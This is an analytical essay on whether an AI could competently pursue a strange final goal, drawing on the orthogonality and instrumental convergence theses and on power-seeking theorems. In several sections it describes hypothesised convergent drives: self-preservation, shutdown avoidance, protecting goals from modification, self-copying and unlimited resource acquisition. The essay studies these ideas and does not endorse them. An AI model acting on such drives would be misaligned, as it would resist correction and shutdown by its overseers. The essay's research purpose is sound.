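# Can an AI Pursue an Unprecedented Goal Through Familiar Human Strategies?

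## The claim and the four premises it needs

Artificial intelligence systems could in principle have goals that no person has ever had. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives three examples: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips in the reachable future. Most writing on such cases is about whether the system would be dangerous. A narrower question is whether a system that learned its skills from human writing could pursue such a goal well, given that the writing contains almost nothing on how to do so.

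One answer is that an AI could pursue an unprecedented goal well, because only the goal is new. People have explained at length how to earn money, find things out and build tools, and these skills are useful to an agent with a strange goal too. A model that has learned these steps could use them to pursue a goal that none of the people who described them had in mind. To count as doing this well, the agent only has to do about as well as the same model does on an ordinary goal that calls for similar steps.

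Whether AI systems will come to have such goals is a separate question about how training shapes goals, not about competence. Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that a pairing of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but hard to build.

### Agents, goals and rewards

A language model is a program that engineers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and lets it act repeatedly, using the result of each action to choose the next. Its policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*.

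Reinforcement learning changes that policy by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to what happens after each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. The philosopher Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that commercial language models are trained first on text prediction and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is one it pursues because it helps with a further goal. Pursuing a goal need not imply feelings or wishes. On Dung's deflationary notion, saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. He suggests that for a system trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function determines the final goal in this sense, even where the reward makes no sense as a goal. For example, some game-playing systems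 have moved in circles indefinitely because that collected points.

Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward can produce broad, real-world ability. The claim about language models doesn't depend on the answer, because a model gets its broad ability from text prediction and is given the odd goal afterwards, through further training or a sentence in its instructions.

The claim draws on two theses from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The case for it rests largely on thought experiments. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Neither thesis explains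 where an agent's skill comes from. Bostrom mostly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence, which is skilled by assumption, whereas a language model has to acquire its skill, and the obvious source is text written by people with other goals.

### Glass spheres of prime weight

Suppose an agent's final goal is to have as many glass spheres as possible whose weight in grams is a prime number (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). No real sphere weighs exactly seven grams, so a sphere counts if its weight is within a hundredth of a gram of a prime. A sensible plan might run as follows.

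| Step | Ordinary goals it also serves | Goal-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money | Almost all of them | No |
| Rent a workshop | Any craft or small business | No |
| Learn glassmaking | Making vases, lenses, marbles | No, except for the choice of weight to aim at |
| Buy a balance | Jewellery, pharmacy, baking | No |
| Write sorting software | Grading eggs or fruit by weight | Only the rule that accepts prime weights |
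| Count the spheres | Any stocktaking | Yes: this total matters to no other goal |

The goal-specific steps, those that serve this final goal and few others, are few and small, though they take some thought. Since the number of spheres matters and glass costs money, the agent should aim at the smallest prime and make two-gram spheres, which in ordinary glass are about 11.5 millimetres across. The tolerance then allows an error of roughly two hundredths of a millimetre in the diameter. A small workshop will often miss that, so the plan needs the balance and the software. No manual recommends two-gram spheres as a way to get more spheres from the same glass, but working this out takes only school arithmetic and a table of densities.

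### What has to be true

The shared-means premise is that plans for unprecedented goals consist largely of subgoals that also serve ordinary goals, as in the table above. If it is false, skill at ordinary tasks is irrelevant, since the agent would spend most of its time on steps that nobody has had a reason to practise.

The best-known support comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model and improve themselves, clarify their goals, act as rational economic agents, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives, because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word, since filing a tax return is a fairly convergent subgoal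 for people and nobody has a drive to do it. His own list has five entries, and each fits the glass-sphere agent:

- self-preservation, because an agent that no longer runs makes no more spheres;
- goal-content integrity, i.e. keeping its present final goal, because an agent with a new goal of making cubes would stop making spheres;
- cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and also useful information, such as the price of glass;
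- technological perfection, e.g. a furnace that wastes less fuel;
- resource acquisition.

A narrow final goal is enough to produce ordinary subgoals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires the subgoal of getting both. Omohundro adds that nothing in a pure chess goal counts against robbing a bank. The goal in this example isn't unprecedented, though, because many people have wanted to win at chess and have written down how.

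Convergence and familiarity are different properties, and a subgoal can have either one without the other. Glassmaking is familiar but useless for most final goals. That is compatible with the shared-means premise, which requires only that a subgoal serve some ordinary goal, not nearly all of them. Some convergent subgoals, however, are quite unfamiliar. In a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes systems that rewrite their own software and copy themselves onto other machines, and no human has done either to himself. Human experience therefore does not necessarily cover everything on a list of convergent subgoals, however long the list is. These works also don't measure how much of a typical plan the convergent part takes up, and whether the word "largely" in the premise is justified depends on that share.

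Bostrom adds that the usefulness of a subgoal depends on the agent's situation. An agent that can't easily get resources, or easily turn them into something useful, may do better not to seek more. If an agent has reliable expert advice, it may need little knowledge of its own.

The next premise, documentation, is that human text describes the shared subgoals well enough for a model to learn to achieve them. If it is false, the model can name the next step and still fail to carry it out. There is some reason to expect human writing to cover these convergent subgoals well. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) describes Omohundro's drives as subgoals that further virtually any goal, and traces human values, virtues and sins to a similar list, with community and reproduction added. If Waser is right, people have long pursued most of these subgoals and have presumably written a good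 deal about them. The argument is conceptual, though, and concerns how to build a safe AI, not what a model can learn by reading.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises the claim that AI systems covertly pursue misaligned goals, states this more directly. It argues that the training data will contain information about the relevant strategies, so it seems reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise them, as they do with other complex planning. This is an assumption about plausibility rather than a measured result, and it is easier to accept for some steps than for others. Bookkeeping is mostly text already, but glassblowing depends on how a softening lump of glass behaves at the end of a pipe, and much of that skill has probably never been written down.

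The glass-sphere agent could hire a glassmaker. Bostrom's remark about expert advice applies here, because an agent that can pay for a skill doesn't need to have it. The documentation premise then has to hold only for earning money, hiring and checking the work, all of which people have described thoroughly, at least while people are willing to sell the missing skills to such an unusual customer.

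The composition premise is that the model can combine known skills in ways it has not seen. People may have written about glass furnaces and about prime numbers, but hardly anyone has put the two in one plan. If the premise is false, the agent manages each step in isolation but fails where the steps have to fit together. For example, it rents a workshop with no gas supply, or has its software sort spheres to a precision that its balance can't measure.

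Failure of a long plan is not by itself evidence against composition. An agent that completes each of six independent steps 90% of the time will complete all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), even if the plan is for something ordinary. The premise fails only if combining the steps in an unfamiliar way lowers the success rate further. Models already seem able to supply intermediate steps that nobody asked for. *Lessons from a Chimp* mentions coding agents that download a software library on their own initiative. But downloading a library to write a program is a very familiar combination of steps.

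The last premise, the direction premise, is that the final goal keeps determining which subgoals the agent pursues and when it stops pursuing them. If this premise is false, the agent may be very competent but pursue something other than its assigned goal. Researchers call an agent's movement away from its assigned goal during a task "goal drift". Bostrom gives a reason to expect an intelligent agent to resist such drift. He expects it to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but to have a reason to keep its final goal fixed, since it is more likely to achieve that goal later if it still has it. This argument assumes that the final goal already governs the agent's choices, which is in doubt for a language model whose goal is one sentence in a long set of instructions and results.

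The other premises make this one harder to satisfy. Most human writing about glass workshops is about ones that sell to customers, so the advice on how to run a workshop comes mixed with the usual reason for running one. An agent that follows the advice closely might make 16-millimetre marbles because people buy them, but these weigh about 5.4 grams and so don't count toward its goal. Selling them for a year to pay for a better furnace is a good plan, but an agent that never stopped selling them would have drifted from its goal.

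An agent still pursuing its final goal can look for a long time like one that has drifted from it. Bostrom describes an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might acquire resources without limit so that it can keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Everything it does still serves its final goal. A subgoal that never seems to end is therefore weak evidence of drift. To identify drift, one has to know whether the agent would drop the subgoal once it stopped helping.

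### Three kinds of unprecedented goal

The four premises do not hold equally well for every strange goal, and much depends on what is strange about it.

The glass-sphere goal is an odd-criterion goal. It concerns familiar things, documented methods can reach it, and only the test of success is peculiar. The claim is strongest here because nearly every step has an ordinary counterpart, text describes most of those counterparts, and the agent can check its progress with a balance and a list of primes. The remaining doubts are about composition and direction. Counting sand and calculating pi are also odd-criterion goals, so two of Bostrom's three examples are about as favourable to the claim as an unprecedented goal can be.

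An undocumented-means goal can be stated in human terms but needs techniques that nobody has written down. One example is the final goal of making every oak in a forest drop its last leaf in the same second. Anyone can understand this goal and tell whether it has been achieved. Money, land and a laboratory would all help, so part of the plan is still familiar, but the central step is a discovery in plant physiology that no one has made. Existing text can help by describing how people do research, but it can't contain the result. The documentation premise therefore fails for the most important step, and success depends on how well the model can make new discoveries.

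A goal that existing methods can serve may also come to need new ones as its scale grows. Paperclips are easy to make, but Bostrom describes unlimited accumulation through self-replicating spacecraft, which nobody has built. An agent making "as many glass spheres as possible" would likewise need new methods once it had outgrown workshops and factories. The claim therefore holds best for the part of the pursuit that existing methods cover.

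An inexpressible goal is one that cannot be stated accurately in existing human concepts. A good description of an example in plain words would disqualify it, but a case can be specified indirectly. Suppose a large neural network with randomly chosen internal settings scores camera images, and an agent's final goal is to make that score as high as possible. A computer can calculate the score of any image, but nobody can say what sort of scene scores high.

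This agent would still find electricity, spare computers and a working camera useful, so a little of the shared-means premise survives. But no human text addresses what to put in front of the camera. If the agent can consult the scoring network freely, it can use trial and error, which people have documented very well. Without that access, it has to reason about the goal in concepts that don't fit. It may settle on a nearby human idea, such as "bright, striped scenes", and then pursue stripes very skillfully. Bostrom notes that an agent whose basic concepts change might rewrite its goal in the new terms. But the human terms available to a language model may contain no faithful translation of this goal, in which case the direction premise fails before the agent acts.

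## Thought experiments about competent agents with strange goals

The idea that an agent can have a strange goal without being less capable is older than language models. Some of the thought experiments that support it come from AI theorists, and others come from moral philosophers who had no interest in machines.

### A million dollars per paperclip

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, supposes that an alien comes to Earth and credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make.

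1. Anyone who takes up the offer has to answer two questions: how many paperclips would result from a given policy π₀, and how to find a policy π for which that number is high.
2. People would have no special difficulty with either question.
3. Both questions are about facts, and the answers do not depend on why anyone wants the paperclips.
4. So there could be an agent that answers them just as well and acts on the answers without payment, because paperclips are what it wants.

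The third step is easier to see in algebra. If N is the number of paperclips, an agent that wants paperclips ranks each policy π by the expected number, E[N | π]. Someone who wants only the money ranks policies by E[1,000,000 × N | π], which is a million times E[N | π], so both rank them in the same order. Real people also want other things, and a second million matters less to them than the first. Arbital therefore raises the offer to a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip, and adds that people would still remember to grow food and eat it.

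Arbital draws a weak and a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong one is that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. Some goals are hopeless for any agent. Arbital's example is making a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from data) of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. People couldn't do that for any amount of money, so an agent that wanted to do it and failed would not be evidence against the thesis.

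The argument compares two agents with the same goal, one that makes paperclips for money and one that wants them. The claim about language models compares how one model does on two goals, a strange one and an ordinary one that calls for similar steps. Getting from Arbital's conclusion to that claim requires adding that people would be about as good at making paperclips for aliens as at making hairpins for shops. This is true, but only because wire, factories and manuals already exist. If the aliens paid for oaks that drop their last leaves in the same second, people would have to start a research programme, which might fail. The payment argument would still hold, since an agent that simply wanted such oaks would be no worse at producing them than the paid researchers, but both could be incapable of it.

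The same limit applies to a comparison in *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page compares minds with different final goals to good drivers steering to different destinations. It also describes someone who desperately needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, and who would not stop on realising that cubes are boring unless something else paid enough. A mind that simply did whatever it calculated would produce the most cubes would have no reason to stop either. The driving comparison suits an odd-criterion goal, which can be reached by familiar methods. It suits an undocumented-means goal less well, because no method for reaching that goal is known yet and existing skill is of limited use.

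Arbital also argues that a paperclip agent would study physics even without being curious about it. This answers the objection that such an agent would neglect electromagnetism, because it cares only about paperclips, and fall behind agents that enjoy physics. Anyone who makes this objection has noticed that studying physics leads to more paperclips. An agent that estimates the effects of its actions at least as well as the objector will notice this too, and will study physics for that reason. This is good support for the shared-means premise, provided the agent does estimate that well.

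### Guns, jobs and oracles

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong observes that someone holding a gun to your head could make you do almost anything, and that you would put great effort into the details. The gun changes what you are trying to do without changing your intelligence. Jobs have a similar effect. People write long, emotional press releases that they do not agree with at all because they are paid to.

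He infers that human subgoals are far more varied than human final goals, and proposes a way to turn any of them into a machine's goal. One part of the program acts as the gunman. It can be simple, because it only has to measure whether the goal is being met and punish or erase the rest of the program if not. The other part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything. Together they form an agent that works hard for whatever the first part measures. In the milder version, the first part is an employer and the wages are an internal reward signal.

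This works only for goals that a simple monitor can measure, such as the glass-sphere goal. Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He concludes that if people could build a human-level AI at all, they could almost certainly build one with any "human-comprehensible" goal, which does not include inexpressible goals.

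Armstrong's argument from oracles is closer to language models. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Armstrong imagines connecting one to a human-level AI with some goal G. Before each decision, the second AI asks the oracle what would follow from each available action, then picks the action that best serves G. The combined system is a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such agents are impossible must also think oracles are impossible. More generally, Armstrong finds it odd to suppose that a system able to predict and plan would lose that ability if its goal changed.

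A language model is also a predictor, and people can ask it about the consequences of actions they would never have chosen themselves. But Armstrong's oracle is accurate about everything by definition, while a language model may predict well about running shops and badly about annealing small glass spheres, so its advice will be good on the first and poor on the second. The oracle argument shows that predictions can serve any goal, but it assumes that accurate predictions are available.

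### Whether the payment case fits a model trained on text

The person who accepts the aliens' offer has spent decades planning for meals, journeys, exams and wages. They can already plan for many goals, and the money makes paperclips a means to several of them. In this sense, payment turns the strange goal into the familiar one of earning a living by making something that somebody else wants. We therefore can't learn from the example how a mind without this background would manage.

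A model trained on text has a partial substitute for the background. Human writing is full of contractors who fill odd orders and engineers who meet specifications they consider silly, so it documents how people find ways to get what someone else wants. If the model's instructions state the strange goal, the model can treat it as a customer's order, and the payment case fits quite well. The spheres are then a means of following instructions, much as the paperclips were a means of getting money. Such a model might behave differently from one that wanted spheres for their own sake, for example if it were later instructed to stop.

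The fit is worse if the model gets the goal from further training rather than from someone's order. The model then has to use its planning skills without the ordinary aims that accompany them in the text. *Orthogonality* argues that for every mind able to work out how to make cubes for pay, there is some other mind in which the same calculations steer its actions directly. Engineers may not be able to produce that other mind by adjusting a particular model. Arbital similarly notes that the orthogonality thesis is about the whole space of possible designs, and that some designs do not allow a free choice of goal. For example, the theoretical agent AIXI-tl can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about creating large diamonds in the world.

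Besides motivating the paperclip maker, the aliens' payments finance the next factory and confirm that the last paperclip counted. An agent that merely wants paperclips has to raise its own funds and check its own results.

### The man who counts blades of grass

An older example leaves out this help. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in geometrically shaped areas, such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Nobody pays him to count. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

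Rawls's example has the same structure as the claim about unprecedented goals. Hardly anyone has ever had the man's final goal, but his main subgoal, earning a living, serves almost every goal, and his clients need not know or care what he does with the fee. Only choosing a lawn and counting the grass are specific to his goal. The example also satisfies the direction premise, since counting is for this man "the end that regulates the schedule of his actions". Presumably he solves as many problems as he needs to live on and spends the rest of his time counting. If he became absorbed in mathematics and stopped visiting the park, he would have drifted from that end.

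Shortly after this example, Rawls discusses primary goods, including liberty, opportunity, income and wealth, which he supposes it is rational to want whatever else one wants. Armstrong notes the similarity to convergent subgoals. However, Rawls explains his list partly by general facts about human wants and abilities. The good he stresses most is self-respect, which an agent making glass spheres could perhaps do without.

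Unlike writers on AI, Rawls used his example to defend a definition of a person's good, which he defines by the plan of life that is rational for that person. He thinks most people enjoy using complex abilities, and he wanted to show that the definition still works for someone who does not. He admits that we would be surprised to meet such a man and would first try other explanations, for example that he counts grass to avoid other people.

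The man's skill at mathematics is a little surprising. If counting grass is his only pleasure, he doesn't enjoy algebra, so he must have learned it either so that he could count grass later or before his tastes became so narrow. Rawls doesn't need to say which. A language model fits the example better than a man does in this respect, because it acquires its skills before the odd goal.

### Mud and Tuesdays

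Rawls assumes that someone could want only to count grass. In her book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe questioned whether anyone can simply want something in this way. Her example is a person who asks for a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he does not want it for anything, he just wants it. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* summarises her view that a series of questions of the form "Why do you want x?" must end with an answer that characterises x as desirable, after which it is pointless or impossible to keep asking. Until the man can say what is good about the mud, we do not understand him as wanting it.

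This problem is about what counts as wanting, and an agent can be competent even if the problem is never solved. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that obtains a saucer of mud in a swamp, in a city and in a desert passes the test, even if it can't say what is good about mud.

Anscombe's example points to a practical difficulty. A glassmaker who receives an order for ten thousand two-gram spheres may ask what they are for, and a buyer with no further purpose may find that hard to answer. A language model might also assume a sensible purpose, because the people in its training text usually have one. It would then plan for making pottery, for example, when the goal was only to have mud. Experiments could test whether models do this.

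Bostrom quotes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* about a man who cares in the normal way about his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. During each Tuesday, he cares about what is happening to him as anyone would. Parfit considers this pattern of concern irrational. Bostrom replies that it need not be unintelligent, since the man could be excellent at prediction and planning. For example, he could compare surgeons and book a painful operation for a Tuesday.

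*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, by the philosopher Sharon Street, distinguishes two readings of the case. On one of them, according to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post in reply, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled the operation. On Monday he therefore has to book the operation and also stop himself from cancelling it the next day. Everyone can understand his goal, and every step towards it is familiar, but it creates extra work that an ordinary preference for less pain would not. An odd-criterion goal can therefore be harder to achieve than an ordinary goal with similar steps, even when all the necessary techniques already exist.

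Street writes more broadly about imagined agents she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent with one another and with the facts. She argues that such agents would have reason to do what their values recommend. As Street describes them, they also never lose sight of their goals. For the direction premise to hold, a real agent must do something similar, even when it has just spent two hundred steps on bookkeeping.

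Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to keep its final goal. Arbital illustrates why with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Gandhi can refuse because he knows what the pill does, but an agent that slowly comes to treat its marble sales as the purpose of the workshop may never face a choice that it recognises as a change of goal.

### Objections about minds and intelligence

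Donald Davidson held that we can ascribe beliefs and desires to a creature only if we share most of its beliefs and desires. If he is right, a completely alien agent could not have goals, because beyond some degree of difference from us, there would be no grounds for calling anything in it a belief or a desire.

This objection does not apply to Rawls's man. He agrees with his neighbours that fees buy food and that lawns have edges, and he wants money, shelter and dry weather much as they do, so his one odd desire is easy to identify. We could also work out the glass-sphere agent's goal by watching it buy a balance and melt down every sphere that weighs four grams. The shared-means premise therefore helps to answer Davidson, because ordinary subgoals are part of what makes a strange final goal recognisable.

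The objection is stronger against inexpressible goals, which shared concepts can't describe. Bostrom allows that a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires could still steer the world effectively towards some outcome. A critic can answer that means-ends reasoning is hard to imagine without something like a desire for the end. Even if Bostrom is right, such a system would be a poor model for one that acquired its abilities from human writing.

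In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for danger from AI uses two notions of intelligence. The prediction that machines will far surpass people is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which takes the goals as given. An AI with general intelligence might reconsider its goal of making paperclips, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never far surpass people.

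Arbital answers an earlier objection of this sort by pointing out that if an agent can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the energy of a star), refusing to call it intelligent does not reduce what it can do. *Orthogonality* adds that a cube-making AI could get top marks in an ethics exam, because working out which action is best is different from acting on the result. These replies address the definition of intelligence, but they don't rule out that, in some actual systems, the training that produces general skill also produces a tendency to question pointless projects. People often question such projects in writing, so a language model could have learned to do the same.

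The claim about competence assumes much less than the argument that Müller and Cannon attack. An agent can run a small glass workshop without surpassing people at anything. Fairly ordinary instrumental skill is enough, provided the agent's reasoning doesn't lead it to abandon the goal.

### From possible to likely

Critics of the orthogonality thesis often complain that its defenders prove something possible and then write as if it were probable. Armstrong's wording became more careful on this point. In an earlier draft of his article, *General purpose intelligence*, he claims that if we could construct human-level AIs at all, we could construct them with more or less any final goals. In the published version, he claims only that there would be "extremely little constraint" on those goals. He also concedes that his results do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, although he thinks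 they make it more likely.

The new wording can still be misread. "Extremely little constraint" could mean that few combinations of goal and intelligence are impossible, which is what Armstrong argues. It could also mean that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's probable goals from its intelligence, which thought experiments cannot establish.

The complaint is usually about which goals AI systems will have, but a similar unsupported inference can be made about their competence. One of Arbital's arguments starts from the number of possible minds. If describing a mind takes a million bits, the claim that some mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. Arbital admits that a sceptic could use the same argument for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect those to be weak or defective. Counting possible minds therefore gives no reason to think that an agent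 with a strange goal would pursue it competently. The payment argument does, because false arithmetic would interfere with every kind of plan, whereas wanting paperclips would not.

People who take the thesis seriously still disagree about how much skill it implies. In the comments on the Arbital article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests the standard that a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that 99% confidence in the thesis would be far too high even if the standard were 50%, though he would then call the thesis very likely. One of his reasons, according to Arbital, is that perhaps only some goals can remain stable in a powerful system, such as those defined directly on its sensory data, because other goals are too hard to supervise when the system is retrained.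 He does not think this is the most probable outcome, but no thought experiment about paid paperclip makers can rule it out.

In all these examples, the author decides how capable the agent is. Armstrong defines his oracle as accurate, and Rawls stipulates that his man "possesses unusual skills." If Rawls had made the man bad at mathematics, the man would have wanted to count grass just as much but would have had no way to earn a living. The examples give good reason to think that a strange final goal is coherent and that having one need not in itself make an agent less skilled. They are not evidence that a particular language model has the skills in the first place.

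## Proofs about which subgoals serve most goals

Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists of convergent subgoals give the shared-means premise some informal support. Later researchers have tried to prove that such convergence exists by working out which actions are best for most goals an agent could have.

### Four places to end up

Suppose an agent's first move takes it either to end state A or to a hub, and from the hub it moves to end state B, C or D. It then stays in the end state it has reached. Its goal assigns a reward to each of the four end states, regardless of how long the agent takes to get there. We don't know the goal, so we treat the four rewards as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

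Each end state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. If A has it, the agent should go straight to A, and otherwise it should go to the hub. So the hub is the best first move for 3/4 of goals, while each end state is the best destination for only 1/4. If the hub leads to N end states instead of three, it is the best first move for N/(N+1) of goals, which is 99% when N is 99.

By the same arithmetic, more goals share the early steps of a longer plan than the last ones. Suppose the hub is having money, which gives access to workshops for glass, metal and wood, and each workshop can make three products. One more end state needs no money, for a total of ten. Getting money is then the best first move for 9/10 of goals, the route through the glass workshop is best for 3/10, and making two-gram spheres there is best for 1/10.

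This calculation treats a reward for making two-gram glass spheres the same way as a reward for making wine glasses, so the result covers unprecedented goals as well as familiar ones. But it doesn't account for how long each stage lasts. If getting money takes a month and learning to make the spheres takes ten years, most of the plan is glassmaking, even though nearly every goal shares its first step. The example therefore supports the idea that strange goals have ordinary subgoals, but not the premise's claim that these subgoals make up most of the plan.

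### The theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general versions of the hub result. They work with finite Markov decision processes. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function R attaches a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count, so an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on receives a total of

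R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An optimal policy makes the expected total as large as possible. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

The total depends only on how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Each policy therefore corresponds to a list of discounted visits, and the agent's options after an action are the set of lists still available. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every list in the second set into a list in the first. In the example, an agent that doesn't discount cares only about where it ends up. Swapping the labels A and B turns "end up at A" into "end up at B", which is one of the hub's three options. The hub's options therefore contain a copy of A's, but not the other way round, because A has only one option.

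The proof uses these swaps:

1. Take any reward function that makes A strictly better than the hub.
2. Exchange the rewards of A and B. Now B has the highest reward, so the hub is strictly better.
3. Two different reward functions never become the same one after this exchange.
4. So every reward function that favours A has its own partner that favours the hub, and the first kind can't outnumber the second.

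This also explains what "most reward functions" means in the theorem. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of redistributing its numbers among the states, a collection they call its orbit. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the other. For example, there are 24 ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the four end states. Six of them give the 4 to A and eighteen give it to B, C or D. The general theorem guarantees only that going to the hub is optimal at least as often as going to A. The three-to-one margin arises because A can swap places with each of three other states, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether more swaps always mean a stronger tendency.

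One version of the theorem holds at every discount rate, but it requires the options to be exactly symmetric, including in how long each takes. The four-state example lacks this symmetry because going through the hub takes an extra move. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the hub itself gives no reward, the hub is best for only 3γ/4 of goals. That is 67.5% when γ is 0.9 and less than half when γ is below 2/3, because an impatient agent often does better by taking the nearest option.

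The other version covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, and it requires only that the long-run outcomes match up. Turner and colleagues use it to argue that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads only to "game over", while other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's actual score.

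Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a range of goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy achieves. The formula subtracts the present state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

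A move that gives an agent more power is not always better for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, moving north lets the agent reach three places where it could stay, and moving northeast lets it reach only two of those three. The agent's power is 3/4 after moving north and 2/3 after moving northeast, but moving north is optimal for only 1/3 of goals and is a detour for the rest. Similarly, an agent that already has a furnace and a bag of glass may have no reason to look for investors, however useful money is in general.

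### Resources and indifference

In the example, money leads to many end states by assumption. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) instead models how resources become useful. Its model universe consists of separate regions, and the agent can act in each. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent adds up the value it assigns to each region's final state, and it is indifferent to a region if that value is the same whatever happens there.

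"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources without a permanent loss of existing ones. For example, building solar panels uses energy at first, but the panels later replace it. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the resources from it would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region, because a strategy that takes none can't do better than the best result possible without them, and by assumption another strategy does. The conclusion still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

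"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy "Bit Universe" in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose those regions contain two 0s, and a region it doesn't care about contains a 0 and a 1. The agent should destroy both bits in the second region and use the energy to turn the two 0s into 1s. Another agent that cared about a different row of 0s would destroy the same two bits and use the energy to flip 0s in that row.

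This model suits goals with odd criteria quite well, since an agent that wants only glass spheres of prime weight is indifferent to almost everything else. The marbles it sells, for example, matter to it only as a source of money. The model can also represent technology as a resource that makes new actions available.

### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful to an agent from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. People often conflate the two. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take a lot of time and could fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to develop advanced technology.

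The milk example is a problem for the idea that nearly every agent will seek resources on a large scale, but not for the shared-means premise, because walking to a shop and paying at the till are ordinary steps.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He assumes that each way the world could turn out has the same expected desirability, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that learning how desirable one outcome is tells us nothing about the others. Given any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. But when there are at least three acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow finds three biases:

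- towards acts that leave less to chance, because an act with many possible outcomes averages over them and so is less likely to be exceptionally good (he also assumes normally distributed desires here);
- towards choices that allow more choices later;
- towards keeping one's present desires, at least in many simple decisions.

The second bias repeats the hub result. In a case he calls "Take or Wait?", the agent can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Waiting is very likely to be better, since taking the first prize is better only if the agent prefers it to every later one. With four prizes and identically distributed desires, the agent should wait 3/4 of the time.

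Gallow agrees with this mathematics but denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. He concludes that the convergence thesis has some grains of truth but is "mostly false".

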